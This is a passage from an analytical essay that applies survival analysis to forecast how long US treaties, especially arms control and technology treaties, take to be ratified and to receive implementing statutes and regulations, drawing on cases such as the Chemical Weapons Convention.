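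| Treaty ratified | Months after signature | Unratified just before (n) | Factor (1 − d/n) | Share still unratified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban | 2.2 | 14 | 13/14 | 92.9% |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile | 4.3 | 13 | 12/13 | 85.7% |
| INF | 5.8 | 12 | 11/12 | 78.6% |
| Outer Space | 8.4 | 11 | 10/11 | 71.4% |
| New START | 10.0 | 10 | 9/10 | 64.3% |
| Seabed | 15.2 | 9 | 8/9 | 57.1% |
| Non-Proliferation | 20.1 | 8 | 7/8 | 50.0% |
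| Environmental Modification | 32.0 | 7 | 6/7 | 42.9% |
| Biological Weapons | 35.5 | 6 | 5/6 | 35.7% |
| START I | 40.2 | 5 | 4/5 | 28.6% |
| Chemical Weapons | 51.4 | 4 | 3/4 | 21.4% |
| Threshold Test Ban | 197.3 | 3 | 2/3 | 14.3% |

The share of treaties the United States had not yet ratified falls to one half at 20.1 months after signing, the median time to ratification. After five years it is 21.4 percent. The final 14.3 percent consists of SALT II and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which the United States never ratified.

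Simple counting would have given the same figures, since 11 of 14 is also 78.6 percent. The two methods agree here because the unratified treaties have all been waiting longer than the slowest ratified one took. They differ when the data include recent treaties. At the end of 1994, for example, only 12 of the 14 treaties had been signed, and the Chemical Weapons Convention had been waiting 23.6 months. Six treaties had taken less time than that, which left 50 percent unratified. The convention then drops out of the count because its later outcome was not yet known. Five treaties remain, so the next ratification, at 32.0 months, multiplies the unratified share by 4/5 instead of 5/6.

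Continuing in this way gives an estimate of 80 percent ratified within five years. Counting the convention as a failure would have given 75 percent, and leaving it out would have given 82 percent. The United States ratified it in April 1997, 51.4 months after signing it, so the true five-year figure for those 12 treaties was 83 percent. All three estimates were too low, and the one that counted the convention as a failure was furthest off.

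### Results for all 31 treaties

The same calculation for the whole table gives a much slower curve.

| Set of treaties | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years | Median (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 arms treaties | 21% | 36% | 50% | 79% | 79% | 20 |
| All 31 treaties | 10% | 19% | 35% | 55% | 61% | 51 |
| 95 percent range for all 31 | 4–25% | 9–36% | 21–53% | 38–71% | 44–76% | 20–127 |
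| Only the 25 ratified | 12% | 24% | 44% | 68% | 76% | 32 |

Dropping the six unratified treaties raises the estimated share ratified within five years from 55 to 68 percent. The error is small in the first months and grows with time, because a treaty that will never be ratified looks like any other for the first year or two. It may therefore have little effect on a six-month forecast.

The ranges, calculated with the method used earlier, are wide. With 31 treaties, the chance of ratification within five years could plausibly be anywhere from 38 to 71 percent. The range for the median wait runs from under two years (the tenth shortest wait) to more than ten (the twenty-second shortest).

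Even these ranges are probably too narrow, because they assume that each treaty's outcome is independent of the others. For example, the Nuclear Terrorism Convention and the Physical Protection Amendment are closer to one case than two, because the Senate consented to both on the same day in 2008 and the United States ratified them two months apart in 2015.

The ten-year figure also depends heavily on the exact cutoff. Four nuclear agreements were ratified between 16 days and eight months after the ten-year mark, and the share ratified rises from 61 percent at ten years to 74 percent at eleven. A forecaster should not give much weight to the flat stretch before ten years or the jump after it.

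The curve can also update the forecast for a treaty that is still unratified after t years. Its chance of ratification in the next s years is 1 − S(t + s)/S(t). Of the 31 treaties, 14 were unratified after five years. The United States ratified two of these (14 percent) in the next five years and eight (57 percent) eventually. A treaty that has waited five years therefore has a much lower chance of ratification in the next five than a new treaty, which has a 55 percent chance in its first five years.

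Kelley and Pevehouse found a similar but smaller slowdown in their larger dataset. Their estimate implies that doubling a treaty's time in the Senate lowers its chance of approval in any given month by about 6 percent, other things being equal, but the evidence that the effect differs from zero is weak. The steeper drop in the 31 treaties rests on very few cases.

### Rejected, withdrawn and abandoned treaties

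The Kaplan-Meier method assumes that a treaty that drops out of the count is as likely to be ratified later as those that remain. That was reasonable for the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1994, but it is wrong for SALT II. Carter withdrew SALT II from Senate consideration in January 1980, six and a half months after signing it, so it no longer had the usual chance of ratification.

For the 14 arms treaties, dropping SALT II from the count at 6.5 months and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty at 36.6 months, when the Senate refused consent to it, gives an estimate of 90 percent ratified after five years and 100 percent in the end. The true figures are 79 and 86 percent. The estimate is too high because the method in effect assumes that the two failed treaties would have been ratified at the same rate as those still pending.

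The solution is to keep a separate running total for each outcome. *Survival of the Notable* (2024), a study of how Wikipedia's editors decide which articles to delete, gives the usual formula. At each time, the total for an outcome grows by the share of cases with no outcome so far, multiplied by the share of those cases that then reach that outcome. A withdrawn treaty can no longer be ratified, but it still counts towards the number of treaties. For the 14 arms treaties, this gives 86 percent ratified, 7 percent withdrawn and 7 percent rejected.

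Of the 31 treaties, 81 percent have been ratified, 3 percent withdrawn and 3 percent rejected. The other four, or 13 percent, have no outcome yet.

Few of these endings are legally final. The Senate can vote again on a treaty it has rejected, as it did with the Treaty of Versailles in 1920. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Senate can dispose of a treaty permanently by a two-thirds vote to postpone it indefinitely, or it can agree to return the treaty to the president. Senators have little reason to do either, since they lose nothing by leaving a treaty in committee.

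A president can nearly end a treaty's chance of ratification by "un-signing" it. The Obama administration signed the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, in 2013 and sent it to the Senate in late 2016. *Key Treaties That Threaten American Sovereignty*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that opposed the treaty, reports that the Senate did nothing with it before Trump un-signed it. A forecaster who gave the treaty a small yearly chance of ratification in 2018 would have been right to cut that almost to zero in 2019, after the un-signing.

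Some treaties that nobody has withdrawn will never be ratified either. Statisticians allow for this by splitting the curve in two:

S(t) = p + (1 − p) × R(t),

where p is the share that will never be ratified and R(t) is the share still waiting at time t among those that eventually will be. If p is 6 out of 31, or 19 percent, then R(t) is the curve for the 25 ratified treaties, with its median of 32 months. This separates two judgments that an average mixes together. A forecaster may think that a treaty is unlikely ever to be ratified but would go through quickly if it were, which was roughly the position of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty before the 1999 vote.

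We can't observe p directly. The five treaties still unratified have together spent about 69 years waiting beyond the seventeenth year after signature. By a common rule of thumb, when something has not happened in 69 years of observation, its true rate could still be as high as 3/69, or about 4 percent a year. At that rate, each of the five would have a one-in-three chance of ratification within the next decade. I think that is unlikely for any of them, but Kelley and Pevehouse's data include delays of more than forty years. For forecasts of ten years or less, the value of p hardly matters, because the curve already includes the treaties that fail.

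### Whether the old rate still holds

These estimates assume that the United States still handles treaties as it did when these 31 were signed, but the drop in the number going through the Senate suggests that it does not. The Senate approved just over 15 treaties a year on average between 1930 and 1999, according to the law professor Oona Hathaway and her co-authors. George W. Bush sent it well over 100 treaties in eight years, most of which it approved, while Obama sent 38 in the same length of time.

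No single official list gives the full count for each Congress since then. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee numbers treaty documents in the order they arrive, so the highest number in each Congress shows roughly how many documents a president sent, though one document sometimes contains two treaties. Approvals are harder to count because the committee's list is incomplete. For example, it dates the last action on a tax agreement with Japan to January 2017, but the Senate approved the agreement in July 2019.

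| Congress | Years | Sent to the Senate | Approved by the Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111th | 2009–10 | 8 | 8 to 12 in 2009–14 |
| 112th | 2011–12 | 8 | (counted above) |
| 113th | 2013–14 | 6 | (counted above) |
| 114th | 2015–16 | 15 | 7 |
| 115th | 2017–18 | 3 | 6 |
| 116th | 2019–20 | 4 | 5 |
| 117th | 2021–22 | At least 3 | At least 3 |
| 118th | 2023–24 | 2 | 1 |
| 119th | 2025 to August 2026 | 1 | None listed |

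The 2009–14 figure is a range because sources disagree about Obama's total. Hathaway and her co-authors count 15 approvals during his presidency, while Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* counts 19, the fewest under any president since Gerald Ford. The lower count covers only treaties that Obama himself sent to the Senate, which may explain the gap. The next two rows come from Bromund's *Treaties in the Age of Donald Trump* (2019), which counts seven approvals in Obama's last two years and six in Trump's first two.

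From 2017 to August 2026, the Senate approved about 15 treaties, roughly as many as it used to approve in a single year. The one treaty that reached it in the current Congress, on legal cooperation with the United Arab Emirates, dates from January 14, 2025, six days before Trump returned to office. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's list shows no action on any treaty after that. The committee was still meeting on December 1, 2026, when it approved seven nominees and several lists of foreign service promotions, but its agenda contained no treaty (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Readout*, 2026).

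Approvals have fallen partly because there are fewer treaties to approve, so a signed treaty's chance of approval has not fallen by nine tenths. Kelley and Pevehouse found that the United States signed at least four multilateral treaties every year until 2003, but only one in each of three later years and none in 2008. Hathaway and her co-authors add that the country already has tax and extradition treaties with most of the partners it wants.

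A better test follows one group of treaties over time. When Obama left office, the Senate had approved 15 of the 38 treaties he sent it, or 39 percent. It approved six more by the end of 2018, four tax agreements in July 2019, and a tax treaty with Chile in June 2023, eleven years after Obama sent it. That brings the total to at least 26 of 38, or 68 percent. In Kelley and Pevehouse's data, the Senate approved about 82 percent of the treaties it received, but their set excludes bilateral treaties, which are usually easier to approve.

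Roll Call's *The Senate's treaty oversight has atrophied just as it's needed most* (2022) cites a 2015 finding by the political scientist Jeffrey Peake that most treaties sent to the Senate languished without a committee or floor vote. That was true of Obama's treaties at the time, but most of them eventually got through, often after a delay longer than a presidency.

The Senate can still approve treaties quickly, though this has become rare. The United States signed the protocols admitting Finland and Sweden to NATO on July 5, 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and the Senate approved them on August 3 by 95 votes to 1.

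### Giving recent treaties more weight

The 31 technology treaties also show the slowdown after 1990 when measured by ratification within five years. The United States ratified 12 of the 15 earlier treaties in that time, but only 5 of the 16 later ones. It ratified 10 of the earlier treaties within two years, but only one of the later ones, New START.

Using only the 16 later treaties would give a five-year estimate of 31 percent, but the 95 percent range would be wide, from 14 to 56 percent. A compromise is to keep all 31 treaties and give older ones less weight. With a half-life of 20 years, a treaty's weight is 2^(−a/20), where a is its age in years. A treaty signed in 2006 then counts half as much as one signed in 2026, and one signed in 1986 counts a quarter as much. The Kaplan-Meier calculation is the same as before, except that d and n are sums of weights instead of numbers of treaties.

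| Weighting | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 31 equal | 19% | 35% | 55% | 61% |
| Half-life of 20 years | 16% | 26% | 45% | 53% |
| Half-life of 10 years | 16% | 20% | 38% | 51% |
| Only treaties signed from 1990 | 6% | 6% | 31% | 38% |

Giving recent treaties more weight reduces the effective sample size. With a half-life of 20 years, the 31 treaties carry about as much information as 25 equally weighted ones, and with a half-life of 10 years, about 17. At 10 years, New START and the Marrakesh Treaty alone would make up nearly a quarter of the total weight. The 20-year half-life seems the better choice, since it moves the estimate a long way toward the recent record without making it depend so heavily on two treaties.

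The weighted five-year estimate is still sensitive to which treaties the table leaves out. New START and Marrakesh are the only treaties in it signed after 2009, and the United States ratified both. Two reasonable additions would be the Arms Trade Treaty and the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, which phases down a class of refrigerants that warm the climate. Governments adopted the amendment in October 2016, and the United States ratified it six years later, in October 2022. Including both treaties lowers the estimate from 45 to 39 percent.

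The figures should also be multiplied by 0.91, because presidents never send 9 percent of signed treaties to the Senate. This lowers the unweighted share of treaties ever ratified from 81 percent to 73 percent, close to the three quarters that Kelley and Pevehouse found. After the same correction, the weighted figures give a 35 to 41 percent chance of ratification within five years for a technology treaty that the United States signs now and takes through the Senate.

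## Estimating the further wait for implementing laws and regulations

A survival curve for ratification does not show when a treaty's duties can be enforced. Eighteen of the 31 treaties needed no new statute to be enforced. Some of these bind only the government, such as the INF Treaty, which obliged the Army to destroy its missiles. For others, existing law already covered the new duties. The remaining 13 needed a new federal statute because they oblige the United States to punish private people, inspect private firms, compensate victims or change the rights of inventors and authors. Congress has passed ten of those statutes.

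The table gives the date each statute became law and how long before or after ratification that was. It also includes the Kigali Amendment on refrigerants, which is not one of the 31.

| Treaty | Statute became law | Months after signature | Compared with ratification |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIPO Copyright | Oct 28, 1998 | 18.5 | 10.5 months before |
| Kigali Amendment | Dec 27, 2020 | 50.4 (from adoption) | 22.1 months before |
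| Marrakesh | Oct 9, 2018 | 60.2 | 4.0 months before |
| Patent Cooperation | Nov 14, 1975 | 64.9 | 12 days before |
| Chemical Weapons | Oct 21, 1998 | 69.2 | 17.9 months after |
| IAEA Additional Protocol | Dec 18, 2006 | 102.2 | 24.6 months before |
| Nuclear Terrorism | June 2, 2015 | 116.6 | 3.9 months before |
| Physical Protection Amendment | June 2, 2015 | 118.8 (from adoption) | 1.9 months before |
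| Supplementary Compensation | Dec 19, 2007 | 122.6 | 5.1 months before |
| Patent Law | Dec 18, 2012 | 150.5 | 9.0 months before |
| Biological Weapons | May 22, 1990 | 217.4 | 181.9 months after |
| Basel, Rotterdam, Stockholm | None | None | Not ratified |

Sorting the 13 treaties from the 18 takes some judgment. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty could arguably be counted among the 13, because it obliges each party to forbid private nuclear explosions, but the Senate refused consent before Congress had to pass a bill.

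### Germ weapons: fifteen years without a statute

The United States ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in March 1975. The treaty obliges each party to take any measures necessary to stop people from making germ weapons on its territory. Making them did not become a specific federal crime until more than 15 years later, when George H. W. Bush signed the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act on May 22, 1990.

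Richard Nixon had ended the government's germ weapons program in 1969, so the missing law concerned private people. The gap also caused little trouble abroad. Wasil and colleagues point out that the convention relies on its members' commitments and has no formal process for inspections, so no inspectorate was expecting filings from American companies.

### Chemical weapons: from the Senate vote to the first inspection

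The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons. It also requires governments to declare civilian plants that make or use certain chemicals, and to open many of them to inspection. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, runs the inspections.

The United States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, in the last days of the first Bush administration, and Bill Clinton sent it to the Senate that November. Bowman (2003), in *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a briefing for Congress, counts 13 hearings over three Congresses. Supporters scheduled a floor vote for September 1996 but postponed it because they were not sure they had enough votes.

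After long negotiations with the White House, senators brought a resolution of ratification with 33 conditions to the floor in April 1997. The two sides had agreed on 28 of them, and the Senate struck the other five, each by a roll-call vote. It consented to ratification on April 24 by 74 votes to 26.

Several of the surviving conditions determined what the later law had to contain. If a company refused entry, officials would need an administrative warrant for a routine inspection and a criminal warrant for a "challenge" inspection, which another member country requests when it suspects cheating. Samples taken in the United States could not go to laboratories abroad. The Senate also specified how the United States should respond if the OPCW leaked a company's confidential information, and capped the American contribution to the OPCW at $25 million, with some exceptions. Other conditions,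 such as annual reports on other countries' compliance, placed no requirements on private firms.

Clinton ratified the treaty the next day. It was due to enter into force on April 29 whether or not the United States had joined, and joining by then gave the country a say in setting up the new organization. If he had waited for the implementing law, he would have missed that date.

The government could open its own sites to inspectors without a statute. Leklem (1998), in *At One Year, CWC Progress Tempered by Limited Transparency*, reports that 35 American military or government-related facilities received initial inspections in the first year. Officials had no comparable power over private companies, so the implementing act had to create it. Bowman describes its main parts:

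- criminal and civil penalties for making, acquiring, keeping, transferring or using chemical weapons, and for helping anyone who does
- authority to seize and destroy illegal chemical weapons
- legal power to make companies keep records and file reports
- procedures for inspecting private sites, including search warrants
- protection for confidential business information

The U.S. Congress' *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* also lets the government take away a violator's export privileges. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court limited the reach of the act's criminal penalties, holding that Congress had not clearly meant to cover a Pennsylvania woman who had put irritant chemicals on a rival's car door and mailbox.

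The Senate passed its version of the bill unanimously on May 23, 1997, less than a month after ratification. The House then attached the text to a bill imposing sanctions over missile aid to Iran and passed the package in November, and the Senate passed it the following May. Clinton vetoed it in June 1998 because he opposed the sanctions, which had nothing to do with chemical weapons. Congress then put the same text into a large spending bill, which became law on October 21.

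Critics had hoped to amend the bill in a House-Senate conference, but no conference took place. The act lets the president refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds, although the treaty has no such exception. Leklem adds that the legislation allowed only one inspection a year at certain plants where the treaty allows two. In *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1998), Amy Smithson warned that other countries would copy these exemptions. The chemical industry, which she noted had supported ratification and accepted the treaty's burdens, was waiting for instructions.

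Those instructions took another 14 months. Clinton assigned duties to the agencies on June 25, 1999, eight months after the act. The Commerce Department proposed rules on July 21 and received comments from 18 respondents. It issued an interim rule on December 30, 1999, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (1999). The rule specified what companies had to declare and set March 30, 2000 as the first deadline. Of the 979 days between ratification and the rule, 544 passed before the act became law and 435 while the executive branch prepared the regulations.

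| Step | Date | Months since signature |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Jan 13, 1993 | 0 |
| Transmittal | Nov 23, 1993 | 10.3 |
| Advice and consent | Apr 24, 1997 | 51.3 |
| Ratification | Apr 25, 1997 | 51.4 |
| Entry into force | Apr 29, 1997 | 51.5 |
| Implementing legislation | Oct 21, 1998 | 69.2 |
| Executive order assigning duties | June 25, 1999 | 77.3 |
| Proposed rule | July 21, 1999 | 78.2 |
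| Interim rule | Dec 30, 1999 | 83.5 |
| First industry declarations due | Mar 30, 2000 | 86.5 |
| First industry inspection | May 2000 | About 88 |

Researchers can easily get these dates wrong. Bowman dates ratification to May 25, 1997 and the act to October 20, 1998, but the Federal Register, the government's official journal, lists April 25 and October 21. The word "interim" can also mislead, because the December 1999 interim rule applied from the day the department published it. The final rule, in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2006), took effect only on April 27, 2006, so measuring to that date would overstate the delay by more than six years.

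### What the gap did to American compliance

The treaty did not allow extra time for Congress to act. Industry declarations were due by July 1997, three months after the treaty entered into force, and the United States missed the deadline. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Issues Chemical Industry Regulation* describes this as more than two years of "technical" non-compliance. The OPCW had planned to inspect American plants in 1999. When it became clear that this would not happen, the OPCW moved some of the inspections to other countries, whose governments resented having their industries inspected more than America's.

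Leklem's April 1998 account also describes diplomatic harm. Washington suspected Iran of holding chemical weapons and doubted that India had declared everything, but its own missing paperwork made it harder to question either country. Because of the American delay, several governments reportedly resisted pressure to ratify faster. José Bustani, the head of the OPCW, told Leklem that "everybody expects the United States to set the example". Other countries were also behind, as only 78 of the 108 members had submitted declarations by then, and many of those were incomplete.

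Sources differ on exactly when the lapse ended. *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, dates the first industry declarations to March 2000, while SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, puts the end of non-compliance in April. The bureau's press release of May 8, *U.S. Submits Information for Chemical Weapons Convention; Inspections Begin this Month* (2000), confirms that the data had reached the OPCW by then. Either way, private plants came under inspection about three years after the treaty bound the country.

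Once the system existed, it worked without much trouble. By February 2006 the department had sent the OPCW about 7,400 declarations and amendments and hosted 67 inspections. An inspection cost a company about $24,000 on average, 55 percent less than the department had predicted in 1999.

### Legislating before ratification

Since the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States has not ratified any treaty in the first table before enacting its implementing statute. The embarrassment of 1997 to 2000 may be one reason, though the dates alone cannot prove it.

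The IAEA Additional Protocol posed a similar problem. It requires companies to report nuclear-related work and gives international inspectors wider access to private sites. The Senate consented in March 2004, but the government held back ratification. Congress passed the implementing act in December 2006 as part of a law on nuclear trade with India. The Commerce Department issued its regulations on October 31, 2008, and the United States ratified the protocol on January 6, 2009. American companies therefore had rules to follow from the day the protocol bound the country, but putting the rules in place first delayed ratification until nearly five years after the Senate vote.

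The Patent Law Treaty followed the same sequence. The Senate consented in December 2007, and Congress passed the statute five years later, on December 18, 2012, to take effect after one year. The United States deposited its ratification in September 2013, so that the treaty and the statute both took effect on December 18, 2013.

For the seven treaties in the first table that the United States signed after the Chemical Weapons Convention and later ratified, the statute came a median of about five months before ratification. So in recent practice, most of the wait for legislation overlaps with the wait for ratification.

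The Kigali Amendment is an extreme case, because the statute came before the president had sent the agreement to the Senate. The amendment covers hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerants that do not harm the ozone layer. In 2017 a federal appeals court ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could not use its ozone powers to make companies that already used these chemicals replace them. Congress then gave the agency new powers in the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act, part of a spending package that became law on December 27, 2020. The act requires an 85 percent cut in the production and consumption of hydrofluorocarbons by 2036.

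The EPA published its main rule on October 5, 2021. Joe Biden sent the amendment to the Senate that November, the Senate consented by 69 votes to 27 in September 2022, and the United States ratified it on October 31, 2022. By then companies had been working under the new limits for ten months, and the limits would have stayed in force even if the Senate had voted no. Forecasts of whether a treaty's rules will become law can therefore differ from forecasts of whether the United States will join it.

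The Kigali statute was one of several that Congress attached to other bills. Six of the 11 statutes in the first table became law inside larger or unrelated measures, including two spending packages, an energy act, the India nuclear law and a surveillance reform act that covered the nuclear terrorism and physical protection agreements. The timing is hard to predict partly because an implementing bill that nobody opposes may still wait years for a suitable larger bill. It can also fail along with that bill, as the chemical weapons text did in June 1998.

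### When existing law is enough, and when Congress never acts

The United States could begin implementing the Montreal Protocol without a new statute because the Clean Air Act had allowed the EPA since 1977 to regulate substances that might harm the ozone layer. The agency proposed limits in December 1987, three months after the United States signed, and issued its first rule on August 12, 1988, less than 11 months after signature and less than four months after ratification. Congress added a fuller program to the Clean Air Act in November 1990, after governments had tightened the protocol. Measuring from signature to the 1990 law would put the delay at more than three years.

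The same agency thus had the power to carry out the original protocol but lacked much of what it needed for the Kigali Amendment. A forecaster can check for such a gap on the day of signature by comparing the treaty's duties with existing statutes.

Presidents have left the Basel Convention on hazardous waste unratified for more than 34 years since the Senate consented to it in 1992, because Congress has never passed the statute needed to implement it. American law has regulated exports of hazardous waste since the 1980s, but more narrowly. The convention also covers household waste, and it requires a government to stop a shipment if it has reason to believe the receiving country will mishandle the waste.

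The United States also lacks the statutes it needs to implement the Rotterdam and Stockholm conventions, though it has partial laws here too. It had already banned or restricted most of the 12 chemicals that the Stockholm Convention first listed.

### From statute to regulation

A criminal ban can work without regulations. Prosecutors could use the 1990 germ weapons act as soon as it passed, for example. But laws that require companies to report or accept inspections, or that divide production limits among them, usually need detailed rules before anyone can comply.

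For the four such statutes with clear dates, the first main rule came 9 months after the act for the Kigali Amendment, 10 for the Patent Law Treaty, 14 for the Chemical Weapons Convention and 22 for the Additional Protocol. The two quickest had dates set by law. Congress gave the EPA 270 days to finish its refrigerant rule, and the agency signed it on the final day. Four cases are too few to fit a curve, but they suggest a wait of one to two years after a statute, and somewhat less if Congress sets a deadline.

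The wait for regulations is much more predictable than the wait for the statute. It also need not delay ratification, since the rules for the Kigali Amendment and the Additional Protocol were in place before the United States ratified either agreement. Agencies can sometimes start earlier under powers they already have. The Commerce Department put the chemical treaty's export limits into effect in May 1999, seven months before its main rule, by amending its existing export regulations.

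### Combining the two waits

The ten treaties with both dates show why adding the median wait for ratification to the median further wait for a statute does not give a sound estimate of the total wait.

The median wait from signature to ratification was 93 months. The median gap from ratification to statute was minus 4 months, because most statutes came before ratification. Adding the two gives 89 months, but the actual median from signature to statute was 109. A forecaster who ignored the negative gaps would overestimate the wait by much more. The two treaties that the United States ratified before legislating had gaps of 18 and 182 months, with a midpoint of 100, and adding that to 93 gives 193 months.

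The median wait for ratification and the median gap between ratification and statute can't be added to get the median total wait, because the treaty in the middle of one list may be at the end of another. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, had the second-shortest wait for ratification of the ten and the longest wait for a statute. Means can be added, so the mean wait of 90 months for ratification and the mean gap of 14 months give a mean of 104 months from signature to statute. But without the Biological Weapons Convention the mean gap would fall to about minus 5 months, and neither mean includes the three treaties that still have no statute.

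A better method is to measure the combined wait for each treaty before summarizing anything. If R is the number of months from signature to ratification and L the number from signature to the statute, then the treaty is both binding and enforceable after

T = the larger of R and L.

For a treaty that needs no statute, T equals R. A treaty is censored if either step has not happened. The Kaplan-Meier calculation is the same for T as for R.

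| Share reaching each point | 5 years | 10 years | 11 years | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 31: ratified | 55% | 61% | 74% | 81% |
| All 31: ratified, with any needed statute | 48% | 58% | 71% | 81% |
| The 13 that needed a statute: statute passed | 8% | 54% | 62% | 77% |
| The 13 that needed a statute: ratified and statute passed | 8% | 31% | 62% | 77% |

The further wait makes little difference to the forecast for all 31 treaties, because only the biological and chemical weapons treaties count as ratified but not yet enforceable after five years. The forecast is far lower for the 13 treaties that needed a statute, because only the WIPO Copyright Treaty was both ratified and enforceable within five years. With the method used earlier, one success in 13 gives an estimate of about 13 percent, with a 95 percent range from 2 to 34 percent.

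That range is wide, and the estimate may reflect more than the need for a statute. The United States signed 11 of the 13 treaties in 1990 or later, when it was generally handling treaties more slowly than before, and a treaty that needs legislation may also move more slowly through the Senate. The ten-year figures are again sensitive to the exact cutoff.

A forecaster at signature may not know whether the treaty will need a statute. In that case the two groups can be mixed:

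P(t) = q × A(t) + (1 − q) × B(t).

Here P(t) is the chance that the treaty is binding and enforceable by time t, and q is the probability that it needs a new statute. A(t) is the share of treaties needing a statute that were binding and enforceable by time t, and B(t) is the share for treaties that didn't need one. At five years, A is 1 out of 13 (8 percent) and B is 14 out of 18 (78 percent). If q is one half, the five-year forecast is about 43 percent. If q is nine tenths, it is about 15 percent. The forecast should start with a high q for a treaty that asks private companies to report their activities or admit inspectors.

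A forecast that includes regulations should use the latest of the ratification, statute and first necessary rule dates for each past treaty. Where the rule's date is missing, a forecaster can estimate it by adding one to two years to the statute's date, then use the later of that estimate and the ratification date.

### How other countries compare

The Chemical Weapons Convention also provides the best comparison with other countries, because the OPCW asks every member what laws it has passed. The OPCW's latest count, *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025), shows that 130 of the 193 members (67 percent) had laws covering all the "initial measures" as of July 31, 2025. These measures are the minimum that even a country with no relevant chemical industry needs, and include definitions, controls on listed chemicals, bans, penalties, jurisdiction over citizens abroad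 and a legal basis for regulations. Another 36 members had laws covering some of them, and 27 had reported none.

Progress has been slow. In 2013, when members agreed on the current criteria, 107 had full laws, and OPCW (2021) counted 118. That is an average of about two more countries a year, and at that pace the remaining 63 would need more than 30 years. An annual compliance report from the U.S. State Department lists 74 members without full laws in mid-2021.

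Writing a bill does not seem to be the main obstacle. The OPCW reviews draft laws for any member that asks, and 25 of the 27 countries without a law had reported having a draft. Some of these drafts have been stalled for years. By contrast, 192 of the 193 members have named a national authority to deal with the OPCW, which a government can usually do without its legislature.

These figures depend on what governments report about themselves. The OPCW received 136 replies in 2025 and generally left a country's status unchanged if the country did not reply. Only 9 of the 27 countries without laws replied, so the figures may miss some new laws. They also show only whether laws exist, not how well countries enforce them.

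The United States was quick by this standard, passing its statute 18 months after ratification and issuing its main regulations after 32. In early 2006, nearly nine years after the treaty entered into force, the Bureau of Industry and Security reported that 35 percent of members had full measures. The comparison is rough because the 2006 figure used older criteria and some members had joined only recently.

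Updating a law can be slow too. Members agreed in 2019 to add new chemicals to the treaty's most tightly controlled list, and the change bound all of them from June 7, 2020. Five years later, only 82 members (43 percent) had put it into domestic law or had laws that updated automatically. Another 12 had begun the process, and 99 had not acted or had not told the OPCW. Part of the difference is that some countries' original laws copy out the treaty's list and must be amended whenever it changes, while others refer to the list in the treaty.

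## Adjusting for what delays or blocks a treaty

The survival curve gives every newly signed treaty the same forecast. A forecaster who knows whether a treaty needs a statute, or who chairs the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, should be able to improve on it. Kelley and Pevehouse have the best estimates of how much such facts matter. They modeled the wait for transmittal and the wait for Senate consent separately, using their 352 multilateral treaties.

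The analysis used Weibull models, a type of survival curve in which the chance of an event can rise or fall steadily over time. The data had one row for each year a treaty waited, so the models could account for changes in the presidency, the committee and the size of each party. There were 1,871 of these treaty-years for the wait for transmittal and 1,406 for the wait for consent.

| Factor | Wait for transmittal | Wait for Senate consent |
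|---|---|---|
| More conservative committee chair | Longer | Nearly 40% longer |
| More seats for the president's party | About 25% longer | No clear effect |
| Democratic president | Shorter | No clear effect |
| Treaty needs implementing legislation | No clear effect | About 40% longer |
| Not a presidential election year | No clear effect | About 40% slower |
| Human rights treaty | No clear effect | More than 15 years longer than an environmental treaty |
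| Arms control treaty | No clear effect | No clear difference from an environmental treaty |

The percentages for the committee chair and for seats correspond to an increase of one standard deviation. Kelley and Pevehouse measured a chair's politics with a score that places members of Congress on a liberal-to-conservative scale based on their votes. They identified which treaties needed legislation by reading the letters that presidents sent with the treaties.

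Arms control treaties appear to have a somewhat shorter wait than environmental treaties, though the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no difference. This is surprising because the Senate's best-known treaty fights have been about weapons. However, the data exclude every treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia.

### How far to trust the percentages

Kelley and Pevehouse give a coefficient of −0.406 for treaties that need implementing legislation, and they explain that negative coefficients mean longer waits. But they also call their scale "accelerated failure time", on which negative coefficients normally mean shorter waits. If they simply reversed the signs, the wait is 50 percent longer (e^0.406 = 1.50). If the coefficients instead describe the chance of consent at each moment, they have to be divided by the model's shape parameter, 0.905, and the wait is 57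 percent longer (e^(0.406/0.905) = 1.57). The article's figure of 40 percent is lower than either and looks like the raw coefficient read as a percentage.

The estimate is also imprecise. With a standard error of 0.207, the 95 percent range for the multiplier runs from 1, meaning no delay, to at least 2.2.

Kelley and Pevehouse's percentages are safer to apply to a technology treaty than their figures in years, which should not be carried over. They convert the 40 percent into six extra years for a human rights treaty under a Republican president, which would wait about 15 years anyway. By their estimates, human rights treaties wait roughly five times as long for consent as environmental ones, so the same percentage would add only a little over a year for an environmental treaty. They also equate a similar 40 percent, for a more conservative chair, with about two years, which does not fit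 the 15-year baseline.

The models end in 2008, before the Senate's approvals fell to about 15 treaties in a decade. The data also have many rows but relatively few changes in political conditions. Control of Congress can change only every two years, so the 42 years of data cover about 21 Congresses, and fewer than ten people chaired the committee in that time. One of them, the North Carolina Republican Jesse Helms, was unusually conservative and unusually willing to hold treaties back, so the estimate for conservative chairs may partly reflect his own behavior.

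### Applying a multiplier to the survival curve

Suppose a feature makes every wait k times as long. At time t, a treaty with that feature has got as far as an ordinary treaty had at time t/k. Its share still unratified is therefore

S(t/k),

where S is the curve for ordinary treaties.

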